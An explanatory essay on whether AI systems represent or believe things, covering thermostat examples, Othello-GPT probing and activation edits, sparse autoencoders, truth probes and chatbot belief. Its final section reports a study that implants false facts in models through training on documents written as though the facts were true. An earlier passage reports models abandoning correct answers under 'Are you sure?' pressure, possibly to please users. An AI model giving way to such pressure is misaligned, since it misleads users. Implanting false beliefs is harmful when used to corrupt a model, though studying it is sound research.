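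None of this would satisfy Searle, because his argument allows that an animal or a robot could meet Bennett's condition and still have only as-if beliefs. The two sides disagree about whether belief requires anything more than a rich enough pattern. Searle thinks that the brain supplies something more but doesn't say exactly what, so it is hard to check whether a given machine has it. Dennett's test is much easier to apply, but anyone who thinks that believing involves consciousness will say that it tests for the wrong thing. The dispute matters less for an ordinary thermostat, which has hardly any of the pattern.

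### A candle under the thermostat

Suppose somebody puts the candle from the earlier example, which keeps a thermostat's sensor 5 degrees warmer than the room, under McCarthy's thermostat when the room is at 20 degrees and it is 10 degrees outside. The table compares the predictions we would make from the mechanism with those we would make from beliefs and wants.

| Question | Prediction from the mechanism | Prediction from beliefs and wants |
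|---|---|---|
| What happens to the heating? | The sensor is at 25, above 21, so the contact opens and the furnace stays off. | The thermostat believes that the room is too hot, so it turns the heating off. |
| How cold will the room get? | The contact closes when the sensor falls to 19, so the room cools to 14 and then stays between 14 and 16. | The room will get too cold. To say how cold, we have to add that the belief is wrong by 5 degrees. |
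| What if the people in the room start to shiver? | Nothing changes, because the sensor doesn't respond to shivering. | The thermostat should realise its mistake and turn the heating on. |
| What if somebody does this every evening for a month? | The same thing happens every evening. | It should learn to ignore the candle. |
| What if the flame touches the case? | The plastic may melt and the contact may jam. | No prediction |

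In the first row, both methods give the same answer, so beliefs and wants add nothing to it. They may still make the thermostat's behavior easier to explain. You can tell a child that the candle will fool the thermostat into thinking that the room is hot. The instructions for one electric blanket warned that if the control was on a cold window sill, it would "think" the whole room was cold and make the bed too hot. Customers could use that advice without knowing what a bimetallic strip was.

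In the second row, the "5 degrees" comes from the mechanism, as would any estimate of how long the room takes to cool. If it is 10 degrees outdoors and the room loses a quarter of a degree an hour for each degree it is above the outdoor temperature, it cools from 20 to 14 degrees in 4 × ln(10/4) hours, or about 3.7 hours.

The intentional stance leads to false predictions in the third and fourth rows. When we take this stance, we ascribe the beliefs that an agent in that position ought to have, and a rational agent that wanted a warm room would soon notice the candle. We can avoid the false predictions by adding that this agent can't see, hear, remember or learn, but we know which abilities to exclude only because we have looked at the mechanism.

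It isn't clear that the thermostat has made a mistake. We could say that it wants the *room* to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is warmer than it is. Or we could say that it wants its *own sensor* to be at 20 degrees, in which case its beliefs are true and it is getting what it wants. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, with or without the candle. A tenant who wanted a warm room would move the candle, and one who cared only about the reading would leave it there, but a thermostat can't do anything that would distinguish the two descriptions. People call the reading a mistake because they put the thermostat on the wall to keep the room warm.

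## What is shown when a neural network is said to represent something?

The designers of an oil lamp or a cruise control decide what each part is for. Nobody does this for the individual activations of a neural network, so anyone who says that a network represents something has to find evidence by experiment. The claim can be weaker or stronger:

1. Someone can read the property off the activations.
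2. The network uses that information to produce its output.
3. If someone changes the activations so that they indicate something different, the output changes to match.
4. The activations can be wrong about the property by the network's own standard, whatever the people studying it expect.

The first claim requires only a correlation, while the fourth requires representation in the stricter sense. Researchers have tested such claims most thoroughly on Othello-GPT, a small network trained on a board game, because they can check exactly what its activations should indicate.

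### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the player then flips the trapped discs to that colour. A list of moves such as "F5, D6, C3" gives the square of each new disc, but you have to work through all the flips to find out which discs are black now.

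Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and its training text was 20 million games of random legal moves. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, or told it which squares are next to each other. In new games, the move it rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for the same network before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

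They then trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's activations as input, to predict whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, while probes of the same kind misclassified about 26% on a network with random weights. These probes were nonlinear, which means that they had a layer of processing of their own. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, always misclassified at least 20% of squares.

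Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect each disc's colour. The network instead codes each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. If the players alternate, a disc is black when it is "mine" on an odd-numbered move or "yours" on an even-numbered one. Colour therefore depends on how the disc's owner pairs with the move's parity, and no weighted sum of the two can express that.

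The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards. Linear probes also work on the networks in *MetaOthello* (2026), which learned several variants of the rules at once, though slightly less well than on networks that learned only one variant.

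### What a probe's score leaves open

A probe might compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a network whose activations merely store the list of moves. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from that list, even if the network never did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this doubt about the original nonlinear probes. The poor results on the random network partly answer it, because a random network's activations also preserve some information about the moves. The linear probes answer it better, because a weighted sum is too simple to work through a game's flips.

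In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more general check for probes of language models, called a control task. Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from the activations. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7, and trains a second probe of the same kind to predict these labels. The network can't have learned them, so any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise. A score of 97% on parts of speech is weak evidence about the network if the second probe scores 93% on the random labels, and much stronger evidence if it scores 50%.

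The input may also give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a "floor", the accuracy that a classifier can reach from simple facts about the input without using the network at all. The "ceiling" is the best accuracy anyone could reach from the full input, and the gap between the two is the headroom. A probe's result is then

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

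For Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. Garg's floor uses facts such as who placed a disc on the square and how long ago, but ignores all flips. It is already right about 80% of the time.

| Probe of Othello-GPT | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 74% | 80% | −30% |
| Nonlinear, for black, white or empty | 89% | 80% | 45% |
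| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 99% | 81% | 92% |

Someone who had never heard of flipping could score higher than 74%, so that score is weak evidence that the network tracks colours. Garg trained these probes on fewer positions than the original researchers did, so the scores are probably too low. By the same formula, Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe would recover about 90%. The result for "mine" and "yours" is strong even with the smaller training set.

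Comparing a probe's accuracy with what can be predicted from the words alone makes more difference for some claims about larger models. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that probes could read the coordinates of named places from the activations of Llama-2, a language model made by Meta. For places around the world, the probes explained 88% to 91% of the variation in the coordinates, while the spelling of the names alone explained 61%. For places in New York City, the probes explained 22% in a small version of the model and 36% in a large one, but spelling explained 33%, presumably because many of the names include a borough or a street number. This is good evidence that Llama-2 has information about world geography beyond what is in the names, but there is hardly any evidence that it has a map of New York. Garg also re-examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social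 status from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 92% to 98%.

Even a probe that recovers all the headroom can't show that the network uses what the probe finds. The network's activations may carry information that has no effect on its output, just as the brain area in Shea's example carries information but the animal could do without that area.

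### Changing the board from inside

The simplest way to test for use is to remove the information and see what gets worse. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This supports the second claim on the list. The third is harder to support, because replacing "plural" with "singular" in the activations has to make "is" more probable than "are", whereas damage to the network could change its output in many other ways.

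Li and colleagues tested Othello-GPT in this more demanding way. They gave the network part of a game and picked a square, for instance one with a white disc. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified that square as black, made the same change in each later layer, and let the network predict the next move. If N moves would be legal on the altered board, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors every illegal move included and every legal move left out. Judged by the altered board, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the moves for those boards, because it was trained only on legal games.

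Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with much less effort. To turn an opponent's disc into the mover's own, they took the direction that their linear probe uses for "this square is mine" and added a multiple of it to the activations:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the list of activations, v is the direction for that square, and α sets the size of the push. They also removed discs by pushing the activations towards "empty".

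| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after many small steps | Errors after adding one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Othello-GPT to an unseen creature that calls out legal moves while you play Othello. You look for the creature and find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. The edits correspond to swapping one seed for the other kind and hearing the next call change to fit the new grid. It would then be hard to argue that the calls don't depend on the seeds.

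### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit can succeed even if the network doesn't normally depend on the part that was edited. Suppose a network stores the same fact in three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. All three are 1 if a disc is black and 0 if it is white, and the output is *a* + *b* − *c*. A probe can read the colour from *b* perfectly. If an experimenter changes *b* from 0 to 1, the output changes from 0 to 1, as predicted. But normally *b* and *c* always cancel, so the output depends on *a* alone. Setting both *b* and *c* to zero would reveal this, because the output would stay the same.

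The direction added to Othello-GPT probably affects its moves through a representation of the board, rather than by directly making certain moves more probable. The direction for a given square is the same in every position, but the moves that ought to become legal depend on all the other discs. An edit that only promoted a fixed set of moves would fail in most positions and produce far more than 0.10 errors.

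Late in the game, though, the board state seems to matter less than the edits suggest. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the network first has the whole board right with the layer at which it first has the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes has the moves right first, and this becomes more common towards the end. By then most of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be using simpler cues. Yet when they edited the board state in 1,000 late positions, the moves still changed as predicted, with 0.11 errors on average. They suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves that work in parallel. A successful edit therefore shows that the board state can control the moves, but not that it produced a particular move in an ordinary game.

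Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested networks without looking at their activations. They gave the networks a little extra training on an invented task in which each board has a random label, 0 or 1. A network that summarises games by their boards should then give the same answer for two different lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. The Othello networks tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these networks tend to build on the set of legal moves, rather than the board, when they learn something new. This is compatible with the editing experiments, because a network can use the board to work out the legal moves it has to produce, and further training can still build mainly on those moves.

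The training data matters too. Li and colleagues had trained another network on most of a set of about 140,000 championship games, and its most probable move was illegal about 5% of the time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) made both networks continue after moves they wouldn't have produced. The one trained on random games still produced almost entirely legal games, while the one trained on championship games failed at once. The two networks have the same design, so anyone who says "Othello-GPT represents the board" needs to specify which one they mean.

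### Harding's criteria

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned experiments like these into three criteria for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property, relative to some task, if

- it carries information about the property,
- the model uses that information to perform the task, and
- it can misrepresent the property.

Probes test the first criterion and edits test the second. For the third, Millière and Buckner explain how to look for misrepresentation in the grammar example. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a plural verb after a singular subject. The researcher checks whether the probe decodes "plural" from the activations. If it does, the researcher shifts the activations towards "singular" and changes nothing else. If the model now predicts the right verb, the mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject's number. If the probe had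 decoded "singular" in the first place, the fault would lie elsewhere, perhaps in how the model chooses verbs.

The same test would work on Othello-GPT. Garg found that the network's top prediction was illegal in only 34 of 58,992 positions across 1,000 games, or 0.06%, but the error rate was 1.3% just after a pass. A pass happens when a player has no legal move, so the opponent moves twice running, and the list of moves doesn't mark this. Positions just after a pass may therefore be a good place to try the test. If the network's activations had "mine" and "yours" the wrong way round when it made these errors, and swapping them back made the illegal prediction go away, that would be a good case of misrepresentation.

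*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two features of Harding's account. First, the criteria are relative to a task, so the same activations could represent a noun's number when the model chooses a verb but not when it translates the sentence. This makes claims about representation less general and so less useful in explanations. The paper also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding, like Shea, wants correct representations to explain success and incorrect ones to explain failure, but a mostly inaccurate representation can still make a system reliably successful at some task. Millikan would presumably agree, since a beaver's slap can be false 49 times out of 50 and still be worth obeying. That example seems to count against tying error too closely to failure, but not against requiring that error be possible.

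Harding's third criterion also depends on something beyond the experiments. A researcher who calls the activations wrong is comparing them with the subject's actual grammatical number, because the probe was trained to find that property. Millière and Buckner point out that the experiments alone don't establish that the activations are *supposed* to match it.

### Features that nobody chose

A probe can only find a property that somebody thought of looking for. Sparse autoencoders are a way to look without a list. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a large stock. In the standard version, it calculates a strength for each feature, f, and then tries to rebuild the original activations, x:

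f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + d

Training adjusts W, b, D and d to make the following penalty as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ...)

The first part keeps the rebuilt activations close to the originals. The second penalizes every active feature, so most features stay at zero for any given input. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

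Goldstein and Levinstein think that this method partly answers the worry that a probe, rather than the model, does the classifying, because the features come from the model's own activations and no outside classifier imposes them. Researchers have found thousands of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that seem to match their labels. Some respond to the same subject in several languages and in pictures, and strengthening a feature steers the model's answers towards its subject. In 2025 work on a related model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for possible rhymes became active before the model wrote the line ending in one of them.

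Othello provides a stricter test, since researchers know what they ought to find. In a 2024 report, sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 of 180 features of the board state. More recent designs do better in some respects. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tried to detect illegal moves without training a classifier on examples, by measuring how far Othello-GPT's activations jump from one move to the next and comparing the jumps just before and just after each move. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, this measure scores the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they measured the jumps in the features of sparse autoencoders instead, several of the eight designs did better, and the best reached about 75%. This is evidence that the features preserve something useful about the game, and perhaps bring it out more clearly.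 But the measure uses all the features at once, so the result isn't evidence that any single feature means what its label says.

A label can also accurately describe what a neuron responds to and still be a poor guide to what it does in the network, because neurons with the same label can have opposite effects. Researchers found 610 neurons in Othello-GPT that respond almost exactly when the board contains a pattern that makes one particular move legal. A natural label for such a neuron would be "G1 is legal". Switching off neurons of this kind in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move by 1.5% on average, but switching off those in the last layer raised it by 15%. The last-layer neurons therefore make the move less likely, possibly because the network was trained on random games and has to spread its probability evenly over all the legal moves.

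The penalty on active features can also distort the labels. Suppose that a network's activations for a Siamese cat are the sum of a "cat" direction and a "Siamese" direction, at right angles to each other and each of length 1. An autoencoder could use two features with a strength of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2λ. Or it could learn one feature that points halfway between them. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so this feature would need a strength of about 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty. The autoencoder may therefore keep its "cat" feature at zero for Siamese cats. Someone who trusted the label would think that the network had failed to recognise a cat, when the error was in the autoencoder.

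### Horse, or horse or cow?

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a 2025 dialogue, John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen argue that most methods for studying the inside of networks cannot recognise a real mistake. They use Fodor's example of a horse. Suppose that a network which cleans up blurry pictures has an activation for horses, and that a picture of a cow at night sets it off, so the network sharpens the picture into a horse. A researcher who looks for whatever correlates best with the activation will run into the disjunction problem, and conclude that the activation means "horse or cow at night" and was correct.

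Researchers often find activations that respond to several unrelated things, and usually conclude that these activations have several meanings. Wentworth and Petersen point out that some of these activations may have only one meaning and sometimes be wrong. Statistics about when an activation occurs can't distinguish the two possibilities, however many pictures the researcher collects.

They suggest solving the problem with a function-based theory like Millikan's, with training in place of natural selection. If training favoured a certain activation because it occurred when there were horses, its function is to indicate horses, and it misrepresents the cow. Wentworth isn't sure this is the right theory but thinks it at least addresses the problem.

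Goldstein and Levinstein also treat training as a kind of selection. Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce the penalty for bad predictions, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals survive. Unlike mutations, changes to the weights are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why that should matter for function.

Suppose Othello-GPT is predicting the next move when eight moves are legal and equally likely. If it gives each a probability of one eighth, its penalty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If it has the wrong owner for one disc, it might give one legal move a probability of only 1 in 1,000 and divide the rest equally among the other seven. Its penalty is then about 10 bits when that move is played, and its average penalty rises to 3.7 bits. Over 20 million games, training will select for activations that get the discs right. This is a reasonable basis for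 saying that these activations have the function of tracking the board, and that they are wrong when they don't match it.

One reader of the dialogue pointed out that past selection may never have ruled out cows at night. If none of your ancestors ever saw one, your brain's response to this cow came about in the same way as its response to any horse you haven't seen before. The reader suggested looking at future correction instead. If a friend tells you that it was a cow, and your "horse" response stops occurring for cows at night, the response was malfunctioning. Researchers can search a network's training data for cows at night, which they can't do with evolution, but if there aren't any, the difficulty remains.

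Another reader doubted that selection applies to single parts. A network could recognise objects perfectly with parts that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine", given enough of them in the right combination. Othello-GPT has parts a little like this. One neuron in its second layer responds when someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are already occupied. It pushes the activations towards "B4, C4 and D4 are yours", which is often right but not always, because the neuron responds whatever the colours of the discs. When it is wrong, later layers correct the result. We could say that the neuron means "A4 is new, and B4 and C4 are occupied", and is never wrong, or that it means "B4, C4 and D4 are yours", and is sometimes wrong. Neander and Millikan disagree about the frog in the same way, and knowing exactly how the network was trained doesn't settle which of them is right.

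### Are wrong predictions enough?

A third reader thought that functions were unnecessary. On this view, the "horse" response to the cow is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, whatever that response was selected for. If you shine a torch at the animal, confidently expecting a horse, and see a cow, you were wrong. If you expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, then "horse or cow at night" described your state accurately, and you made no mistake. This reader also wanted to say that someone can mistake a comet for a star even if telling comets from stars never helped anyone's ancestors survive.

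The proposal works well for Othello-GPT, whose predictions anyone can check against the rules. It is also clear about the neuron: if the later layers correct its push, the final prediction is right, so there is no mistake. Under a theory based on function, the push could still be a mistake that the later layers repaired. The first answer is enough for someone who only wants to know how the network will play, but a researcher who wants to know why the later layers are there needs the second.

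Both standards are harder to apply to models trained on ordinary text. Petersen notes that a language model which writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting correctly, since some texts do continue that way. The sentence is false by the standards of its readers, as a false sentence in an encyclopedia would be. Millière and Buckner agree that predicting the next token seems to give a model's states functions that concern only language, such as keeping track of a sentence's subject. But they also report Mollo and Millière's argument that later training can give states the function of representing the world, because when people rate a model's answers for factual accuracy, training favours states that help to make the answers accurate. On this view, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to represent things outside language, and having them wouldn't be enough.

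This argument has a version of the horse problem too. People who rate answers can only reward what they take to be accurate. If most of them share a false belief, training will favour a state that leads the model to repeat it. That state could have the function of indicating what is true or of indicating what raters will accept, and it is wrong only on the first reading. In Othello, what is true and what training favours can't differ in this way, because the rules of the game determine which moves appear in the training data.

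## Does a language model believe or know what it says?

A road map represents Paris as being in France, but nobody thinks the map believes it. A network could likewise represent many things without believing any of them. With a chatbot, it is also unclear what the believer would be, a question that doesn't arise for a thermostat.

### Network, assistant and character

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a doctor in the year 1700, and it writes that bleeding the patient will cure the fever. There are three candidates for the believer:

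- The base network is the product of the first stage of training, which consists of predicting text. It continues whatever comes before, whether that is a flat-earth pamphlet or an astronomy textbook. Millière and Buckner describe it as good at completing text but unable to follow instructions reliably or hold a conversation.
- The assistant is the network after further training, which makes one manner of answering far more probable than others. If you ask it plainly about fevers, it will advise against bleeding.
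- The character is whoever the text presents as speaking. Here that is the doctor, who recommends bleeding.

The doctor believes in bleeding only in the way a character in a novel might, so the advice is not evidence that the assistant has a false belief about fevers. When people ask whether a chatbot believes that Paris is in France, they usually mean the assistant. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about inner representation mainly concern the network, while those about dispositions to act mainly concern the chatbot built on it.

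In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that a bare network doesn't really know anything. If it makes "Burundi" probable after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", it has in effect answered a question about which words tend to follow those words in human writing. On this view, something counts as a belief about the world only if the believer can revise it in light of evidence from the world.

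In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two co-authors described chatbots as playing characters. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object. It answers yes or no to each question and names an object when the player gives up. But if the player has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The character claimed to have an object in mind, but the system had not selected one. A chatbot that writes private notes before replying could record an object there and stick to it. In a 2024 note, Shanahan added that the first paper was about using words like "knows" with care, and that people had misread it as a claim that language models are nothing but predictors of words.

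### Four claims about the same fact

"The chatbot knows that Paris is in France" can express claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What it takes | Something that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| It contains the information. | Somebody can recover the fact from it by a suitable method. | An encyclopedia |
| It answers reliably. | It gives the right answer nearly every time somebody asks. | A pocket calculator |
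| It believes it. | It also relies on the fact in other answers, inferences and actions, and would give it up if the evidence changed. | A traveller who is wrong about the time of a train |
| It knows it. | The belief is true, and not just by luck. | A traveller who has read the timetable |

A model can contain a fact without reliably answering questions about it. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", which ask about the same relationships in reverse. A person who believed that Pfeiffer was Cruise's mother could normally answer both.

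### From answering to believing

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the boldest position. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, their argument starts from people's ability to tell when somebody has answered a question. By the same standards, a chatbot that replies "Paris" has answered one. Answering only makes sense if the answerer has beliefs about what the question was and what the answer is, and intends to give that answer. Mental states come in networks, so anyone who is justified in saying that the chatbot answered is also justified in ascribing those beliefs to it.

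Cappelen and Dever think that looking inside a network is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding mental states. They imagine a module that constrains how a person's brain works but isn't part of its neural circuits. Researchers who recorded only neurons firing would never find the module, although they couldn't explain the brain's behaviour without it.

The weak point of the argument is the word "answered". A calculator answers 56 when you enter 7 × 8, and nobody infers that it has beliefs about multiplication. The argument needs the chatbot to answer in the richer sense in which people do, and it doesn't show this by noting that everyone naturally says "it answered". Cappelen and Dever can point out that a chatbot, unlike a calculator, also explains its answers, corrects them and draws conclusions from them. This is a good reply, but it depends on how consistently the chatbot does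 these things over many exchanges.

### Belief as a pattern

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. He argues that someone has a belief if they have the right pattern of acting, feeling and reasoning, whatever goes on deep inside them. Suppose two friends, Trina and Jordan, both recoil from plaid dungarees and share every other reaction to them, but have entirely different inner workings. A strict theorist might say that Trina *believes* the dungarees are hideous and Jordan merely "schmelieves" it. We would then need a third word for what the two have in common. Schwitzgebel thinks this third word would be the useful one, because people care about what their friends will do, feel and conclude. He thinks "believe" already has this meaning, or should.

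Feelings are part of the pattern, so a system with no conscious experience would be at best an in-between case. Nobody has an agreed test for consciousness in machines, and Schwitzgebel expects the dispute to last a long time. He therefore introduces "belief*", with an asterisk, for the pattern without the experience. A language model believes* that P if:

1. it consistently says P when somebody asks about P directly;
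2. it often says P when P matters to something else that it is writing;
3. it rarely denies P or anything that plainly follows from it, or writes as if it didn't know;
4. when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to its text, it commonly draws that conclusion;
5. these dispositions are fairly stable unless it gets new evidence against P.

For Paris and France, language models do well on all five conditions. They did less well on other subjects when Schwitzgebel tried them in March 2025. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, first answered iron. It then gave the atomic number as 27, listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. That model had no belief* about the matter when it started its answer. Developers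 have since replaced both models with much more capable ones, so these failures are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the conditions apply to any model. They are deliberately vague, since people are inconsistent too and "believes" has no sharp boundary when applied to them.

Schwitzgebel thinks that talk of belief will be hardest to avoid with robots. Suppose a nursing robot always fetches a patient's pills from the second drawer, and somebody moves them while it is away. It goes to the second drawer, says that the pills are supposed to be there, asks whether anyone has moved them, and starts to search. "It believed that they were still in the drawer" explains all this in a few words. He predicts that people will forget the asterisk marking this use as non-literal, and that the meaning of "believes" will change until the word is literally true of such machines, just as the meaning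 of "jaws" changed to include the jaws of a wrench. If the word changes in this way, its widespread use will not be evidence that robots have experiences.

### Are the dispositions stable?

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have inner representations of the world, whether a theory of representation stresses information, causal effects, structure or selection. They think it is still an open question whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to count as believers. On theories like Dennett's, an agent believes whatever would have to be true for its actions to achieve its goals, so a system that acts haphazardly has no beliefs, even if it represents the world.

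They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs to chatbots. Shanahan and others have noted that slightly rewording a question can produce very different behaviour. In a 2023 experiment, Laban and colleagues tested the effect of pressure by giving ten language models seven kinds of classification task and challenging each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The challenges contained no evidence against the first answers, so these changes violate Schwitzgebel's fifth condition. Those models are old, and a newer one might keep its answers on the same tasks.

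Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, so agents in different conversations need not agree. This would account for differences between conversations, but not for a model that changes its answer within one when asked whether it is sure. The second is that the model's beliefs are stable but it doesn't always say what it believes, perhaps because it is trying to please the user. That could be true, but to test it, researchers need evidence of the model's beliefs that doesn't come from its answers, because otherwise they could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

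Programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks provide better evidence of stable dispositions than question-and-answer sessions do. A coding agent might read an error message, look for the fault in one file, find nothing and move on to another, following a plan it wrote at the start. It is natural to say that the agent at first believed the fault was in the first file. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate because the user sets the agent's task, and because many agents start each session with no memory of the last. The lack of memory seems the lesser problem. People with severe amnesia still believe things, if only for a few minutes, and an agent that keeps notes between sessions doesn't have the problem.

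The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it, because you ought to revise your beliefs when such evidence turns up, and you ought to do something only if you can. A language model's weights never change in ordinary use, which seems to count against its having beliefs, but its activations change with each new text. If you tell a chatbot that a meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, it will plan around Thursday for the rest of the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the activations could amount to beliefs even if the weights don't. On this account, a chatbot that nobody is using still contains the information that Paris is in France, but its activations could amount to that belief only while it is processing text to which the fact is relevant.

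Beliefs also come in degrees. According to Millière and Buckner, Keeling and Street argued in 2025 that all three main ways of measuring a model's confidence are unreliable. You can ask the model how sure it is, but the program picks the words of its reply partly at random. You can ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the count depends on a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2, the user will get these answers:

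| Temperature | "Paris" | "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |

The network is the same in every row, so the count can't simply measure its confidence. The remaining method is to read the probabilities directly, but they are probabilities of words, and a belief is about a fact. The network might give "Paris" only 0.55 because it gives 0.40 to "The", as the start of "The capital is Paris".

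### Looking for belief inside the network

Other researchers have looked for beliefs in the activations. In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions that an inner state has to meet to count as something like a belief:

- Accuracy: it tracks the truth in cases where we would expect the model to get things right.
- Coherence: it fits together logically with the model's other states of the same kind. If the model takes a sentence to be true, for instance, it should take the negation to be false.
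- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works for geography, chemistry and any other subject.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes that were supposed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. Azaria and Mitchell had trained such a probe on the activations for affirmative sentences, each labeled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained this way did worse than chance on the negations of the same sentences. A probe that ignored the word "not" and classified 90% of the affirmative sentences correctly would classify only 10% of their negations correctly. Millière and Buckner suggest that the probes had learned something like "is a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia".

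These results count against the probes, but the network may still distinguish truth from falsehood. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe later work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two relevant directions in the activations. One of them, G, separates true sentences from false ones in general. The other, P, also separates them, but it points the opposite way for negated sentences. In a simplified form,

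activations = average + t·G + t·s·P

where t is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't tell the two directions apart, so it will learn to measure along G + P. Suppose that G has length 1, P has length 2, and they are at right angles. The probe's scores are then:

| | True | False |
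|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1 + 4 = 5 | −5 |
| Negated | 1 − 4 = −3 | 3 |

The probe gets every negated sentence wrong, even though the network distinguishes true sentences from false ones. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence could learn to measure along G alone, which would classify all four cases correctly.

Friedman and Duede also mention Marks and Tegmark, who found that sufficiently large models have a clear linear structure for truth and falsehood, and that changing the activations can make a model treat a false statement as true. This is good evidence for accuracy and uniformity, but Goldstein and Levinstein still find the evidence for use unclear. A direction that seems to track truth might also instead track what most people say or what experts accept, since all three nearly always agree in an ordinary list of labelled sentences. Popular misconceptions, such as the claim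 that people use only a tenth of their brains, would be a better test because the truth differs from what many people say.

### Planting a false fact

A different approach is to implant a false belief in a model and see how much else changes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) used three tests of how deeply a model held an implanted fact. The first was whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as rough estimates that depended on it only through several steps of reasoning. The second was whether the model kept to the fact when challenged or when examining its own answer. The third used probes to compare the activations for the implanted fact with those for facts the model had learned in the ordinary way.

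Stating the false fact in a prompt or editing a small part of the network didn't implant it deeply, but further training on many documents written as though the fact were true often did. The model then behaved much as it did with its genuine knowledge. Claims that contradicted basic facts about the world were often fragile even after this training, and the probes could tell them apart from what the model had learned before.

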